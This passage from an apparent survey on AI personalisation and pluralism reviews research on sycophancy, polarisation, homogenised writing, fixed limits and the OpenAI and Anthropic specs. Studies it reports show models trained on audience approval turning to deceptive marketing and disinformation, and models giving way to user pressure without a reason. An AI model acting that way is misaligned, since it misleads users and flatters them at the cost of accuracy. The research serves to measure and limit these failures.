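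A model that gained nothing would win 50% of the time. "Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

The best-known figures from this experiment are relative, which makes them sound more dramatic. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, for example, is from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs some results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced that gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

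Even so, misleading messages increased in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences saw the messages but not the facts behind them, so they couldn't reward accuracy. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou checked one result with real people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

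Each model in this experiment learned from the majority's choice, so the results concern pooled approval. The experiment didn't test models trained on each user's own approval, which could learn to tell different users different falsehoods. That would damage shared facts more than telling everyone the same falsehood, which critics could at least find and correct in public.

### Measuring whether a model gives way

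A model that agrees with everyone can pass a test of distributional pluralism. If it tells each resident that their view on car-free streets is right, its answers match the residents' views exactly, but no resident hears an opposing argument. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore argue that a test of pluralism should also cover what happens within a conversation when a user objects.

Their Pluralistic Repair Score does this by grading each reply that follows pressure, meaning a message in which the user insists or complains without offering a new reason:

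$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_t\, S_t\, G_t$$

n is the number of replies to pressure, and t is the index of each reply. S_t is 1 if the reply acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses, and G_t is 1 if it names the opposing view or evidence. R̃_t is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if it changes mainly because of pressure but gives some new reason, and 0 if it gives way without a new reason. Each reply's score is the product of these three values, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

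In their example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns that the money might lose its value just when the user needs it. When the user says the model is being too cautious and should just confirm the plan, the model endorses it. The model scores 0, even though its two replies together cover both sides. It could have scored 1 by saying that people reasonably differ over how much risk to take, but that the user hadn't addressed the problem of needing the money after a crash.

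Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 such exchanges on subjects including health, finance and personal relationships. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of them and GPT-4o on 100, and three independent people graded the replies:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
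| Changes of position that simply gave way | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Claude's average score is hard to reconcile with another reported result. Only 11.6% of its replies to pressure acknowledged the limits of the view expressed, and any reply that didn't must score 0. The average across all 198 exchanges therefore couldn't be higher than 0.116. A correct figure might make the model look even worse, but the discrepancy makes the exact scores unreliable.

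The user in the test also never offered a new argument, so the models had little good reason to change their answers. In a third of the exchanges the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it may have improved the answer. Graders counted ambiguous changes as giving way, which probably makes the share of principled changes too low, although the paper describes that share as an upper bound. The result suggests that these two models, neither now its company's newest, often gave way to insistence alone. Both gave way least when the user's claim could be checked against facts, and most over relationships and work.

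The score also depends on what the grader counts as a good reason. A grader who accepts only scientific evidence would mark a model down for changing its view after hearing about a user's experience, while another might consider the change reasonable. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting how scores vary between graders with different standards.

### Whether agreement hardens views

Cheng and colleagues also measured what sycophantic advice does to the people who receive it. After reading or discussing the advice, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they (or the person in the hypothetical dilemma) were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares those who had the sycophantic model with those who had the other one:

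| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical dilemma | 2.07 points higher (62%) | 1.34 points lower (28%) |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 1.03 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effect remained after the researchers accounted for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect. The version in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that a single conversation reduced participants' willingness to take responsibility.

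These figures compare two AI models, so they don't show how much of the gap came from one model making people more certain and how much from the other making them less certain. Participants also reported what they intended to do, which may not be what they did. But the effect on certainty is large for such a short conversation, especially since people had good reason to hold firm views about their own quarrels.

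Hardening could drive people apart if both sides of a quarrel had their own agreeable assistant. Two flatmates who argue about the rent, for example, might each describe the argument to their own chatbot. If each ends up about a point surer of being right and half a point less willing to apologise, the quarrel becomes harder to settle, although neither has heard anything false. Cheng and colleagues studied only one side of each conflict, so this is an inference. Applying it to politics is a larger one, because people there already have parties, newspapers and friends to tell them they are right.

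The most direct study of public issues found no clear evidence that chatbots, personalised or not, change people's opinions more than a written statement does. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some read a statement opposing their view. Others debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that started on the opposite side, and for half of them the chatbot also had a profile of the participant. On a five-point scale, opinions moved by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the ordinary chatbot and 0.93 after the personalised one. Neither chatbot's effect was statistically distinguishable from the statement's.

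The chatbots moved more, by 1.19 points without a profile and 1.48 with one. This narrowed the average distance between person and chatbot from about 3.5 points to 1.7. Participants underestimated this movement and rated the two chatbots about equally sycophantic.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation increased the movement on both sides, but the evidence for this is weak. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two chatbots about one time in ten. The chatbots also moved towards neutral on average, so some may have been returning to their usual balanced manner after playing an assigned role.

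The study recorded how far each person's opinion moved but not in which direction, so someone whose view hardened by one point counted the same as someone whose view softened by one point. The results therefore can't show whether the debates drew people towards the other side or entrenched them, which is the change that matters most here.

### What people see

Shared facts depend partly on what people encounter, so some researchers study exposure instead of opinion. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used the YouTube histories of 97 American adults in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. For each short stretch of viewing, they took 30 videos that YouTube had recommended and asked a language model to reorder them to suit the viewer. They tried GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8.

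The main results cover viewers whose recent history leaned right, because the data contained few left-leaning ones. They show how often a video of a given kind ranked above one that wasn't, with 50% expected by chance:

| How the videos were ordered | Videos sharing the viewer's politics | Conspiratorial or extreme videos |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 50% | 48% |
| Similarity to the viewing history, without a chatbot model | 69% | 68% |
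| Language model told only to personalise | 59–71% | 50–62% |
| Language model also told to broaden the list and demote extreme videos | 13–24 points lower than when told only to personalise | 24–43% |

Personalising the list made it more relevant but more one-sided. Two of the models promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't. A simple measure of similarity had much the same effect as the language models, so the cause seems to be matching videos to people's history, whichever technology is used. The additional instructions reversed the effect on extreme videos but removed most of the gain in relevance, though the list was still at least about as relevant as YouTube's own.

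Nobody watched videos from the reordered lists, so the experiment shows what viewers would have been offered, not what they would have chosen or believed. The software that labelled videos as conspiratorial or extreme was also imprecise. When the researchers checked it against human judgements, more than a third of the videos it flagged didn't qualify.

Personalising by subject can even expose people to opposing views. In a further test with artificial viewing histories, when a viewer had watched only one side's videos about abortion or immigration, the language models were more likely to recommend the other side's videos on that subject than the viewer's own side's videos on another subject. But they favoured the viewer's own side on elections, and generally did so when all the available videos were about the same subject.

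Evidence from YouTube gives limited support to the fear of filter bubbles. Ghasemian and colleagues cite recent audits that found no "rabbit holes" leading viewers to extremist videos and only very mild political narrowing. The audits also found that users chose extreme content themselves when it was offered. Experiments with automated accounts found that YouTube's recommendation system steered viewers with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. Researchers still disagree about whether the system favours one political side.

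The 50% in the table fits these findings, but it concerns only the order of the 30 videos, not whether YouTube had already chosen videos that suited the viewer's politics. The YouTube findings may also not apply to chatbots, which can rewrite the content of an answer for each user. They give us reason not to assume that personalisation always creates bubbles, but they don't prove that chatbots won't create them.

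### Evidence that opinions become more alike

Many people now write and edit with the same few models, which could reduce disagreement instead of deepening it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those used it heavily. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without access.

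Abdulhai and colleagues say heavy use led to this increase, but their experiment doesn't establish that. They assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Those who used the model lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people without it. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was.

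A second experiment avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in different directions, while all three models changed it more and in much the same direction. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes altered the argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, but the edited version said the country wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

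The two experiments suggest that essays can become alike in different ways. The essays about money became more neutral, while Abdulhai and colleagues describe the edited essays about cars as becoming more supportive of cars. A shared model can therefore pull people towards the middle or towards one side, depending on its default position.

Earlier work measured sameness without asking what people concluded. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) defines the homogenisation of an essay d as its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic:

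$$h(d) = \frac{1}{|D_t| - 1}\sum_{d' \in D_t,\; d' \neq d} \text{sim}(d, d')$$

D_t is the set of essays on topic t, and sim scores how alike two essays are, from 0 to 1. Essays people wrote with InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, were significantly more alike than essays people wrote alone.

Some of this concerns form more than opinion. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), AI revision reduced the gap in cohesion between the least and most cohesive thirds of a set of student essays from 1.40 points to 0.05, but a more cohesive essay can still make an unusual argument. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the writing more uniform but left its core content the same. That conflicts with the self-driving car experiment, although the difference may depend on how much of the writing people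 hand over.

### How both can happen

Whether a model brings views together or drives them apart depends on how closely it follows each user. Suppose c is the model's default position on an issue and v is a user's view. The model answers at c + w(v − c), where w measures how far it adapts. If the user then moves a fraction a of the way towards the answer, the new view v′ satisfies

$$v' - c = (v - c)\left[1 - a(1 - w)\right]$$

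Take two users at −4 and +4 on a scale from −10 to +10, a default of 0, and users who move halfway towards what they read:

| How far the model adapts (w) | Answers | Users' new views | Distance between the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly (0.25) | −1 and +1 | −2.5 and +2.5 | 5 |
| Exactly to the user's view (1) | −4 and +4 | −4 and +4 | 8, as before |
| Beyond the user's view (1.5) | −6 and +6 | −5 and +5 | 10 |

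A model that only repeats its users' views back to them leaves those views as far apart as before. It may still make users more certain, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and they miss an answer that might have brought them closer together. The model pushes users further apart only if it takes more extreme positions than they do. The chatbots in Jiang and colleagues' debates moved towards their users' positions but on average stopped well short of them, which is closer to the first row than the last. A long conversation in which user and model keep encouraging each other could produce the result in the last row, but a ten-minute debate with a chatbot that starts on the other side is unlikely to show it.

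The same model can also behave differently from one task to the next. A request for an essay gives it little to adapt to, so the user gets something near its default, whereas an account of a quarrel indicates which side the user wants it to take. Two residents could use one assistant to write opposing letters about car-free streets, with the same structure, tone and stock phrases. Researchers who measured style would find that the residents' writing had become more alike, while those who measured opinion might find that their views had moved apart.

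Homogenisation and fragmentation can even occur together in people's opinions. Suppose three residents of the centre rate a plan at 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and three in the suburbs rate it at 1, 3 and 5. An assistant that infers where people live gives each of them their neighbourhood's average view, and they adopt it. The ratings become 7, 7, 7 and 3, 3, 3. Statisticians divide the overall variance into variation within groups and variation between them:

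| | Within neighbourhoods | Between neighbourhoods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.67 | 4 | 6.67 |
| After | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Overall diversity has fallen, so an average similarity score would rise. But the two residents who agreed on 5 no longer agree, and they were the only overlap between the neighbourhoods. If the assistant also exaggerated each neighbourhood's view, the variation between neighbourhoods would rise too.

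To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a personalised model, a shared model or no model, and control how heavily they use it. The experiment would need to last for weeks and measure which way opinions move, how certain people feel, and how far apart opinions are within and between groups. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses part of this design, comparing the ideas of writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two specialised ones.

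Researchers should test for shared facts separately from shared opinions, since two people can disagree about car-free streets while accepting the same traffic figures. They could ask both sides the same factual questions, check whether both accept the same correction, and have each side explain the other's best argument in terms the other would recognise. If the personalised group did worse than the others on these tests while its opinions did not change, that would be direct evidence for the last step.

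## Fixed limits on what a model will adapt to

A fixed limit is a restriction on a model's behaviour that no user's or group's preference can lift. The model still uses preferences to choose among the permitted answers. Unlike a welfare floor, a fixed limit applies to each answer separately.

### Limits and penalties

Let u_i(x, y) be how much user i likes answer y to prompt x, and let L(x) be the set of permitted answers. A model with a fixed limit looks for

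$$\max_{y \in L(x)} \; u_i(x,y)$$

A developer could instead allow every answer and subtract a penalty for the harm it does, h, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$\max_{y} \; \left[u_i(x,y) - \lambda\, h(x,y)\right]$$

A penalty and a fixed limit give different results when a user strongly prefers a harmful answer. Suppose a parent asks how to discipline a child, and an assistant that has learned from this parent's ratings can recommend either harsh punishment or a calmer method. The two answers start out equally likely, β is 0.1 as in the earlier streets example, and the developer subtracts 1 from the reward for the harsh answer. If the parent's ratings give the harsh answer a reward 0.8 higher than the calm one before the penalty, the assistant recommends harsh punishment about 12% of the time. If the difference is 1.2, it does so about 88% of the time. Under a fixed limit, it never recommends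 harsh punishment in either case.

A bigger penalty would stop this parent, but to set it the developer has to guess how strongly anyone will ever want the harmful answer. If rewards have a ceiling, a penalty well above it works almost like a fixed limit.

A limit applies even when a user has a good reason for an exception. In the example of the ten users, a ban stopped the person with an emergency, while a charge let them go ahead. Limits therefore suit harms that hardly any preference could justify. When a harm is sometimes worth accepting, a penalty works better.

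A limit can still depend on the facts, which is why L(x) depends on the prompt. A model might tell a nurse what dose is lethal but refuse to tell someone who sounds suicidal. Whether it answers depends on how harmful the request appears, not on how much the user wants an answer. Ordinary memories weakened safety in Guo and colleagues' tests by making harmful requests look innocent.

### Limits set by law, companies and users

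Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of control over personalisation, in which a lower layer may never override a higher one. The top layer is the law, including international rights frameworks, which rules out severely harmful material such as child abuse images or incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants. Each company or developer community then sets its own limits within the law, which may reflect ethics, community norms, strategy or profit. Users control what remains, such as the reading level, the style and what the model remembers about them.

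The users' zone is therefore the overlap between what a model can do, what the law allows and what the company allows. As models improve, they can do more, so laws and company rules have to cover more. A law can also ban something before models can do it, such as producing dangerous content in a language they don't yet write well.

Limits set at the company layer apply only to that company's products. Kirk and colleagues imagine one developer that lets users steer a model towards far-right or far-left values and another that permits only centrist positions. Choice between companies protects users from a single developer's preferences, but it protects third parties much less, because a person who wants to harass somebody can switch to the company with the weakest limits.

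The scheme sets out who may restrict personalisation, but not what they should restrict. Kirk and colleagues suggest that John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit any personalisation that harms nobody else, whereas the ideas of Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas could require personalisation to serve the common good. An assistant that always takes its user's side in a quarrel would probably fail the common-good test. It might pass Mill's, depending on whether depriving the other person of an apology counts as a harm.

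### Human rights as the outer limit

A developer could also use human rights as the limit without waiting for a government to write them into law. Korinek and Balwit saw human rights as a record of what people already agree on. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude took principles from sources that included the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic uses the constitution in a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles during training. This training influences what the model learns, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow the principles.

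A human-rights limit has the advantage that people can use it to condemn a law, but rights are broad and can conflict. The Universal Declaration forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment but doesn't specify whether that includes smacking a child. It also gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education, which a strict parent could cite to defend smacking.

### Competence within three constraints

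Kazeev and Phan want a model to pursue one objective, competence, within three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The user still chooses the goal, and competence means solving the user's actual problem. They argue that developers should judge competence by results, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers, rather than by whether the user liked the advice.

They attach a test to each constraint. Developers can test accuracy by checking a model's forecasts and whether the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. An honest model doesn't say what its own estimates indicate is false or misleading, leave things out strategically, or distort its confidence to win approval. Developers can test honesty by rewording a question and seeing whether the model's stated confidence follows the wording instead of its estimates. Lawfulness mostly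 means refusing to do things such as fabricate evidence, arrange bribes or help people evade legitimate courts.

A model is not allowed to break a constraint to be more useful. If no helpful answer satisfies all three constraints, it refuses, which is always permitted. Kazeev and Phan use the example of exaggeration to explain why honesty has to be a constraint. Patients are more likely to keep taking a treatment if they are overconfident in it, so a model rewarded only for results would learn to mislead them for their own good. A penalty for dishonesty wouldn't rule this out, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. With honesty as a constraint, the model can still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would, but it can't invent anything.

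They then loosen the scheme slightly, accepting a standard of integrity that is higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute, because an assistant that scolded everybody who asked for a sales pitch would lose its customers. Under this standard, the model writes the persuasive pitch but refuses to make up a testimonial. The ban on stating falsehoods stays fixed, but how much spin the model allows depends on what customers accept, so users can move that limit collectively but not individually.

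Above these constraints, Kazeev and Phan leave plenty of room for pluralism, which they divide into tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Surface conventions | Language, formality, religious holidays, usual diet | Adapts the form of its answer but not the substance |
| Legitimate trade-offs | Individualism or collectivism, economic growth or conservation | Adapts its recommendations, or presents the range of reasonable views |
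| Violations | Treating a bribe as acceptable because it is customary, or repeating misogyny as often as a population expresses it | Doesn't adapt |

The first tier also covers missing information, such as which country's law applies when someone asks whether a contract is enforceable. A model that assumes American law without saying so isn't being neutral, and the best solution is often to ask. The only local convention this tier excludes is imperial units. In the second tier, a model has to adapt to help competently. For example, career advice that assumes a user will put personal ambition before family is bad advice for someone who won't.

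A value belongs in the second tier if no external benchmark makes one side clearly correct and a model can adopt either side without breaking the constraints or becoming less competent. This test allows more than Kazeev and Phan seem to intend. They say that views about gender roles have no external benchmark, so an assistant could advise a couple on the assumption that wives should obey their husbands while remaining accurate, honest and, in many places, lawful. The scheme has no general rule against subordinating or harming other people, so only separate safety boundaries could block such advice. Kazeev and Phan mention that these boundaries would still block lawful but harmful output, but they don't say what the boundaries are.

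### Three requests

The three schemes agree about an easy request and come apart on harder ones.

| Request | Layers of control | Human rights | Competence within constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meal plan that follows a religious diet | The user decides | Supports it, as religious practice | Adapts, as a surface convention |
| Advice on an informal payment to an official | The law decides if it bans such advice, otherwise the company | Counts against it, because everyone has a right of equal access to public services | Won't help with the payment, but will help with lawful routes |
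| Advice on disciplining a child harshly | The law decides where it bans the practice, otherwise the company | Counts against it, but how strongly depends on interpretation | Must give the evidence of harm and recommend what works |

A religious diet is difficult to accommodate only if the model guesses the user's religion. An assistant that infers it from a name or a neighbourhood may be wrong, and Kirk and colleagues list categorising people without their consent among the risks of personalisation. Under the scheme of constraints, the model can also adapt to the diet but not change the facts about it. If a user with diabetes wants to fast, the assistant can plan meals around the fast, but it can't say that fasting is safe for her just because she would like to hear it.

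**The informal payment** is a competitive want that can leave everybody worse off. Suppose 100 people are waiting for permits, and anyone who pays €20 to an official moves to the front. Each person has a reason to pay, but if they all do, the order of the queue stays the same and the officials have €2,000. Kazeev and Phan argue that most lawbreaking is of this sort, because it is self-interested and shifts burdens onto others. A model that followed their scheme could tell the applicant the official fee, how to complain about a delay and, since it is true, that many people pay. It wouldn't advise her on how much to offer.

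Suppose a nurse at a public clinic demands cash before she will treat a sick child. The father would be paying for treatment his child may otherwise not get, not to jump a queue. A ban on helping with any bribe would stop the model from helping him, whereas the emergency would outweigh a penalty. The developer could also narrow the limit to cover paying for an advantage but not giving in to extortion. That limit would still be fixed, since no preference could lift it, but the model would have to tell the two situations apart, and people who wanted an advantage would soon learn to describe themselves as victims.

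The case of **harsh discipline** shows that the limits lack a rule about harm. Requiring advice to be lawful doesn't settle the matter, because many countries allow physical punishment at home. To be accurate, the model has to mention the evidence of harm. Whether its advice is competent depends on the parent's goal. Harsh punishment is poor advice if the parent wants the child to turn out well, but it might count as competent if the goal is silence within five minutes and the advice is judged by its results. The child has her own interests but didn't choose the goal, so her protection has to come from the unspecified safety boundaries. A human-rights limit covers her more directly because she has those rights herself.

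### What OpenAI and Anthropic fix

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains hard rules that neither users nor developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on the model) can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. The model may insult a user who asks to be "roasted", because politeness is a default, but a hard rule forbids it to help anyone build a bomb.

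In the October edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories of request. In those, it should refuse or give a "safe completion", which helps only as far as is safe. OpenAI's examples of harmful requests include instructions for self-harm and help with a violent act. OpenAI says these cases put empowering the user in direct conflict with preventing harm, and that its general goals are too broad to resolve the conflict. The self-harm example goes beyond Mill's principle because it protects the user rather than other people.

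Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants Claude to act, and Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, explains the approach. Anthropic thinks a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to judge new situations well, and that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. But rules also make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, so Anthropic keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes actions that Claude should never take. Fortune reports that one of these actions is giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

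Neither users nor "operators", the businesses that build on Claude, can lift a hard constraint. Elsewhere the boundary depends on Claude's judgement, so it is more like a penalty than a limit: a good enough reason can change the answer. Relying on judgement should treat the father at the clinic better than a flat ban would, but it also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to predict what Claude will refuse, or to show that it refused one group unfairly.

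OpenAI and Anthropic can each change the limits that are fixed for their users. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the February 2025 edition as a chain of command with five levels, in which whoever occupies the platform level can change the rules. OpenAI has since revised the spec. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, links to an edition from December 2025, less than two months after the October one. The legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic's constitution with a real contribution to transparency, though he thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he also points out that the constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators.

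Training a model on a written limit also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When OpenAI tested how well its models complied with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall, so they don't always do what the document says. The score doesn't show how often they broke a hard rule, because it covers everything from honesty to the quality of the work, and a model could lose many points on style alone.

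### Whether the limits carry one culture's values

Critics of Kazeev and Phan's scheme could say that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are modern Western values passed off as universal. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of these values comes from within some tradition, but they reply that each has a test that doesn't depend on public opinion. Accuracy can be checked against facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates, and lawfulness by whether officials apply the rules predictably. For example, a poll can't change whether a vaccine is safe. Attitudes to bribery or gender roles have no such test, so a developer who wants a model to reflect them has to count opinions.

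This shows that a developer can apply the standards without polling anybody, but not that the standards should outrank values that nobody can measure. Suppose a family asks an assistant to write a cheerful letter telling their dying grandmother that she will recover. They know she won't, but they think the truth would be cruel. An external test can establish that the letter is false, but not that honesty matters more here than kindness. Kazeev and Phan would let the assistant write gently and hold back the worst news until later, but not state the lie. Many people in every culture would disagree with each other about whether that is right.

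They also reply that the alignment community already accepts these standards in practice. That doesn't help much, since the objection is that a small community with a similar background has chosen for everyone else. Their better argument is that accurate information, competent help, honesty and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal a person might have. They compare these to the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which people want whatever else they want. For example, the applicants in the permit queue may all regard paying as normal and still prefer a queue in which nobody pays, so a model that refuses to help them pay isn't necessarily imposing a foreign value. The officials would disagree because they would lose the money.

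Limits based on human rights have a broader origin than a company's own list. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, although eight abstained and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. But someone still has to interpret these limits, and if a company in San Francisco decides what "degrading" means, its definition will reflect its own culture.

### When the law is unjust

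Lawfulness is the weakest of the three constraints, because laws can require or protect the harms a limit should prevent. Kazeev and Phan reply that they are defending the rule of law, meaning predictable rules that bind citizens and the state alike, not obedience to every statute.

Kazeev and Phan apply this mainly to laws about what a model may say. Some laws require silence, such as the European "right to be forgotten", which can oblige a search service to omit certain results about a person. A model should obey such a law as narrowly as it can and disclose the omission where that is legal. Where disclosure is illegal, the developer should publish which kinds of legal restriction affect the model's answers. When a law requires a falsehood, the model can often decline to discuss the subject. But some governments require models to endorse particular claims. No answer then satisfies every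 constraint, so the developer has to obey or leave the market. Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both.

These arguments are less useful to a user whose own life is illegal. Suppose two men in a country that criminalises same-sex activity ask how to rent a flat together without attracting police attention. Pointing out that most lawbreaking is selfish doesn't address their situation. Predictability doesn't help them either, because a government that prosecuted every gay couple would be applying its law more uniformly than one that prosecuted a few. Kazeev and Phan forbid only the evasion of "legitimate" adjudication, which might leave room for helping the men, but a model can't use predictability to determine which courts are legitimate.

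The layers proposed by Kirk and colleagues have the same problem. National laws and international rights frameworks are together at the top, and Kirk and colleagues don't say which prevails when a national law violates a right. A limit based on human rights would give a clear answer in the two men's case, because the law can be judged against it as well as the request. But a company that acted on it would break some countries' laws, or at least help its users break them, and might have to withdraw from those countries, leaving the men without the assistant.

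### Limits that silence some groups more than others

The same limit can affect groups very differently. Suppose a developer stops a distributionally pluralistic model from saying that smacking children is necessary. If 60% of parents in one country and 10% in another believe it is, the model can no longer express the majority view among parents in the first country, but loses only a minority view in the second. The limit also protects more children in the first country, so its unequal effects alone don't make it unfair.

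A limit can also block things it was never meant to block, as moderation tools did with reclaimed slurs. Suppose two communities each send 10,000 messages, 60 of which are abusive, and a limit on abusive language catches all the abusive ones. If it blocks 300 messages from the first community and 60 from the second, the first loses 240 legitimate messages and the second loses none. A report that gave only the overall figure, 1.8% of messages blocked, would hide this difference.

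Somebody also has to decide which messages are "really" abusive. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that the problem goes deeper, because a system can collect many people's opinions and still force them into categories that those people can't challenge. In one project that Mushkani examines, 30 community organisations helped to shape an image generator for public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the developers used majority votes to choose a preferred image from each pair. Participants often judged a pair neutral, which might have meant that they were torn, that the images didn't show enough, or that the answer depended on the context, but a vote for one image or the other doesn't record any of this.

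People who saw the resulting images preferred them more often than the original model's, so the simplification had some value. But groups can disagree about whether the same street feels safe. If the developer later banned "unsafe" scenes, the ban would rest on whichever meaning the voting had favoured. Mushkani accepts such simplifications if developers limit their scope, document the reasons, keep a record of dissent and give the people affected a way to appeal or have the category revised. These conditions come from a conceptual analysis with 11 expert interviews and three case studies, and nobody has yet shown that meeting them makes limits fairer. They are also demanding, since publishing a constitution or a Model Spec helps document the reasons but doesn't by itself give users a way to appeal.

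Wu and Bodhwani point out that a safety limit changes what each form of pluralism can cover. They therefore advise researchers to report what they restrict, who defined the restriction, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

Kazeev and Phan recommend a different check: testing whether the answers a model adapts for each group stay within the limits. This would find groups for whom the model permits too much, such as employers who get help with hiring their relatives, while the survey's check would find groups from whom it withholds too much. A developer who ran only one check could, without noticing, worsen the problem the other would find, much as a more lenient policy on reclaimed slurs made ShieldGemma less sensitive to hostile ones.

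## Who decides where the limits lie

Suppose two countries with 100 adults each have to decide whether a chatbot may recommend smacking children. Sixty adults in the first country and ten in the second would allow it. If the countries vote separately, the first allows it and the second forbids it. If they vote together, both forbid it by 130 votes to 70. The first country also has 50 children. If they could vote and all voted against, that country would forbid it by 90 votes to 60, even voting alone.

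The result of a vote on the limits depends on who votes, and that can't be decided by vote alone, because somebody has to choose the voters first. The result also depends on how the proposals are worded. People might reject both "A chatbot may recommend smacking" and "A chatbot may advise parents against smacking", which would leave the model with little to tell a parent who asks.

Someone also has to decide which limits a vote can change. If a majority can vote to let a model help drive a minority out of town, the limits protect only people the majority already tolerates. If nobody may propose that, someone must have set a limit before the vote. An earlier vote could approve these choices, but someone would first have to choose its voters, question and limits, which leads to a regress.

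A company that sets the limits itself also makes a first choice that nobody authorised, so the regress is no reason to leave the decision to developers. Every democracy began with voting rules that no vote under those rules had approved. Citizens can accept such a beginning more easily if they can change the rules later. Proposals for AI therefore need a justification for the first choice and a rule for who can revise it.

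### Principles that people with different outlooks can accept

Gabriel argues that developers who let a model learn its principles from people still have to choose which people it learns from. If they train it to imitate a moral expert, they have to pick the expert, and if they train it on the behaviour of millions, they have to decide whether to include sociopaths and fundamentalists. They can't settle these questions from data on what people do and believe, because people can be wrong about what they ought to do.

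His alternative is to look for principles that people with different moral outlooks can all endorse on reflection, through a process they consider fair. Summarising this idea in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that a fair process gives no party an arbitrary advantage, so people may accept its result even if they would have preferred another. The premise is that moral disagreement will last but that people can still agree on how to live with it.

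Setting limits by agreement works only if most people are willing to look for fair terms. A man who believes that his religion should govern everyone won't endorse a principle that treats other religions equally. Including him gives him a veto, but excluding him as unreasonable assumes a standard of reasonableness that he had no part in choosing.

People can also agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, a project in which people in several countries valued accessibility in AI for education. Nigerian participants took it to mean the quality of the answers, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. If a principle requires only that AI be accessible, the company training the model has to choose between these meanings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make the same criticism of the common aim of making AI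 "helpful, honest, and harmless".

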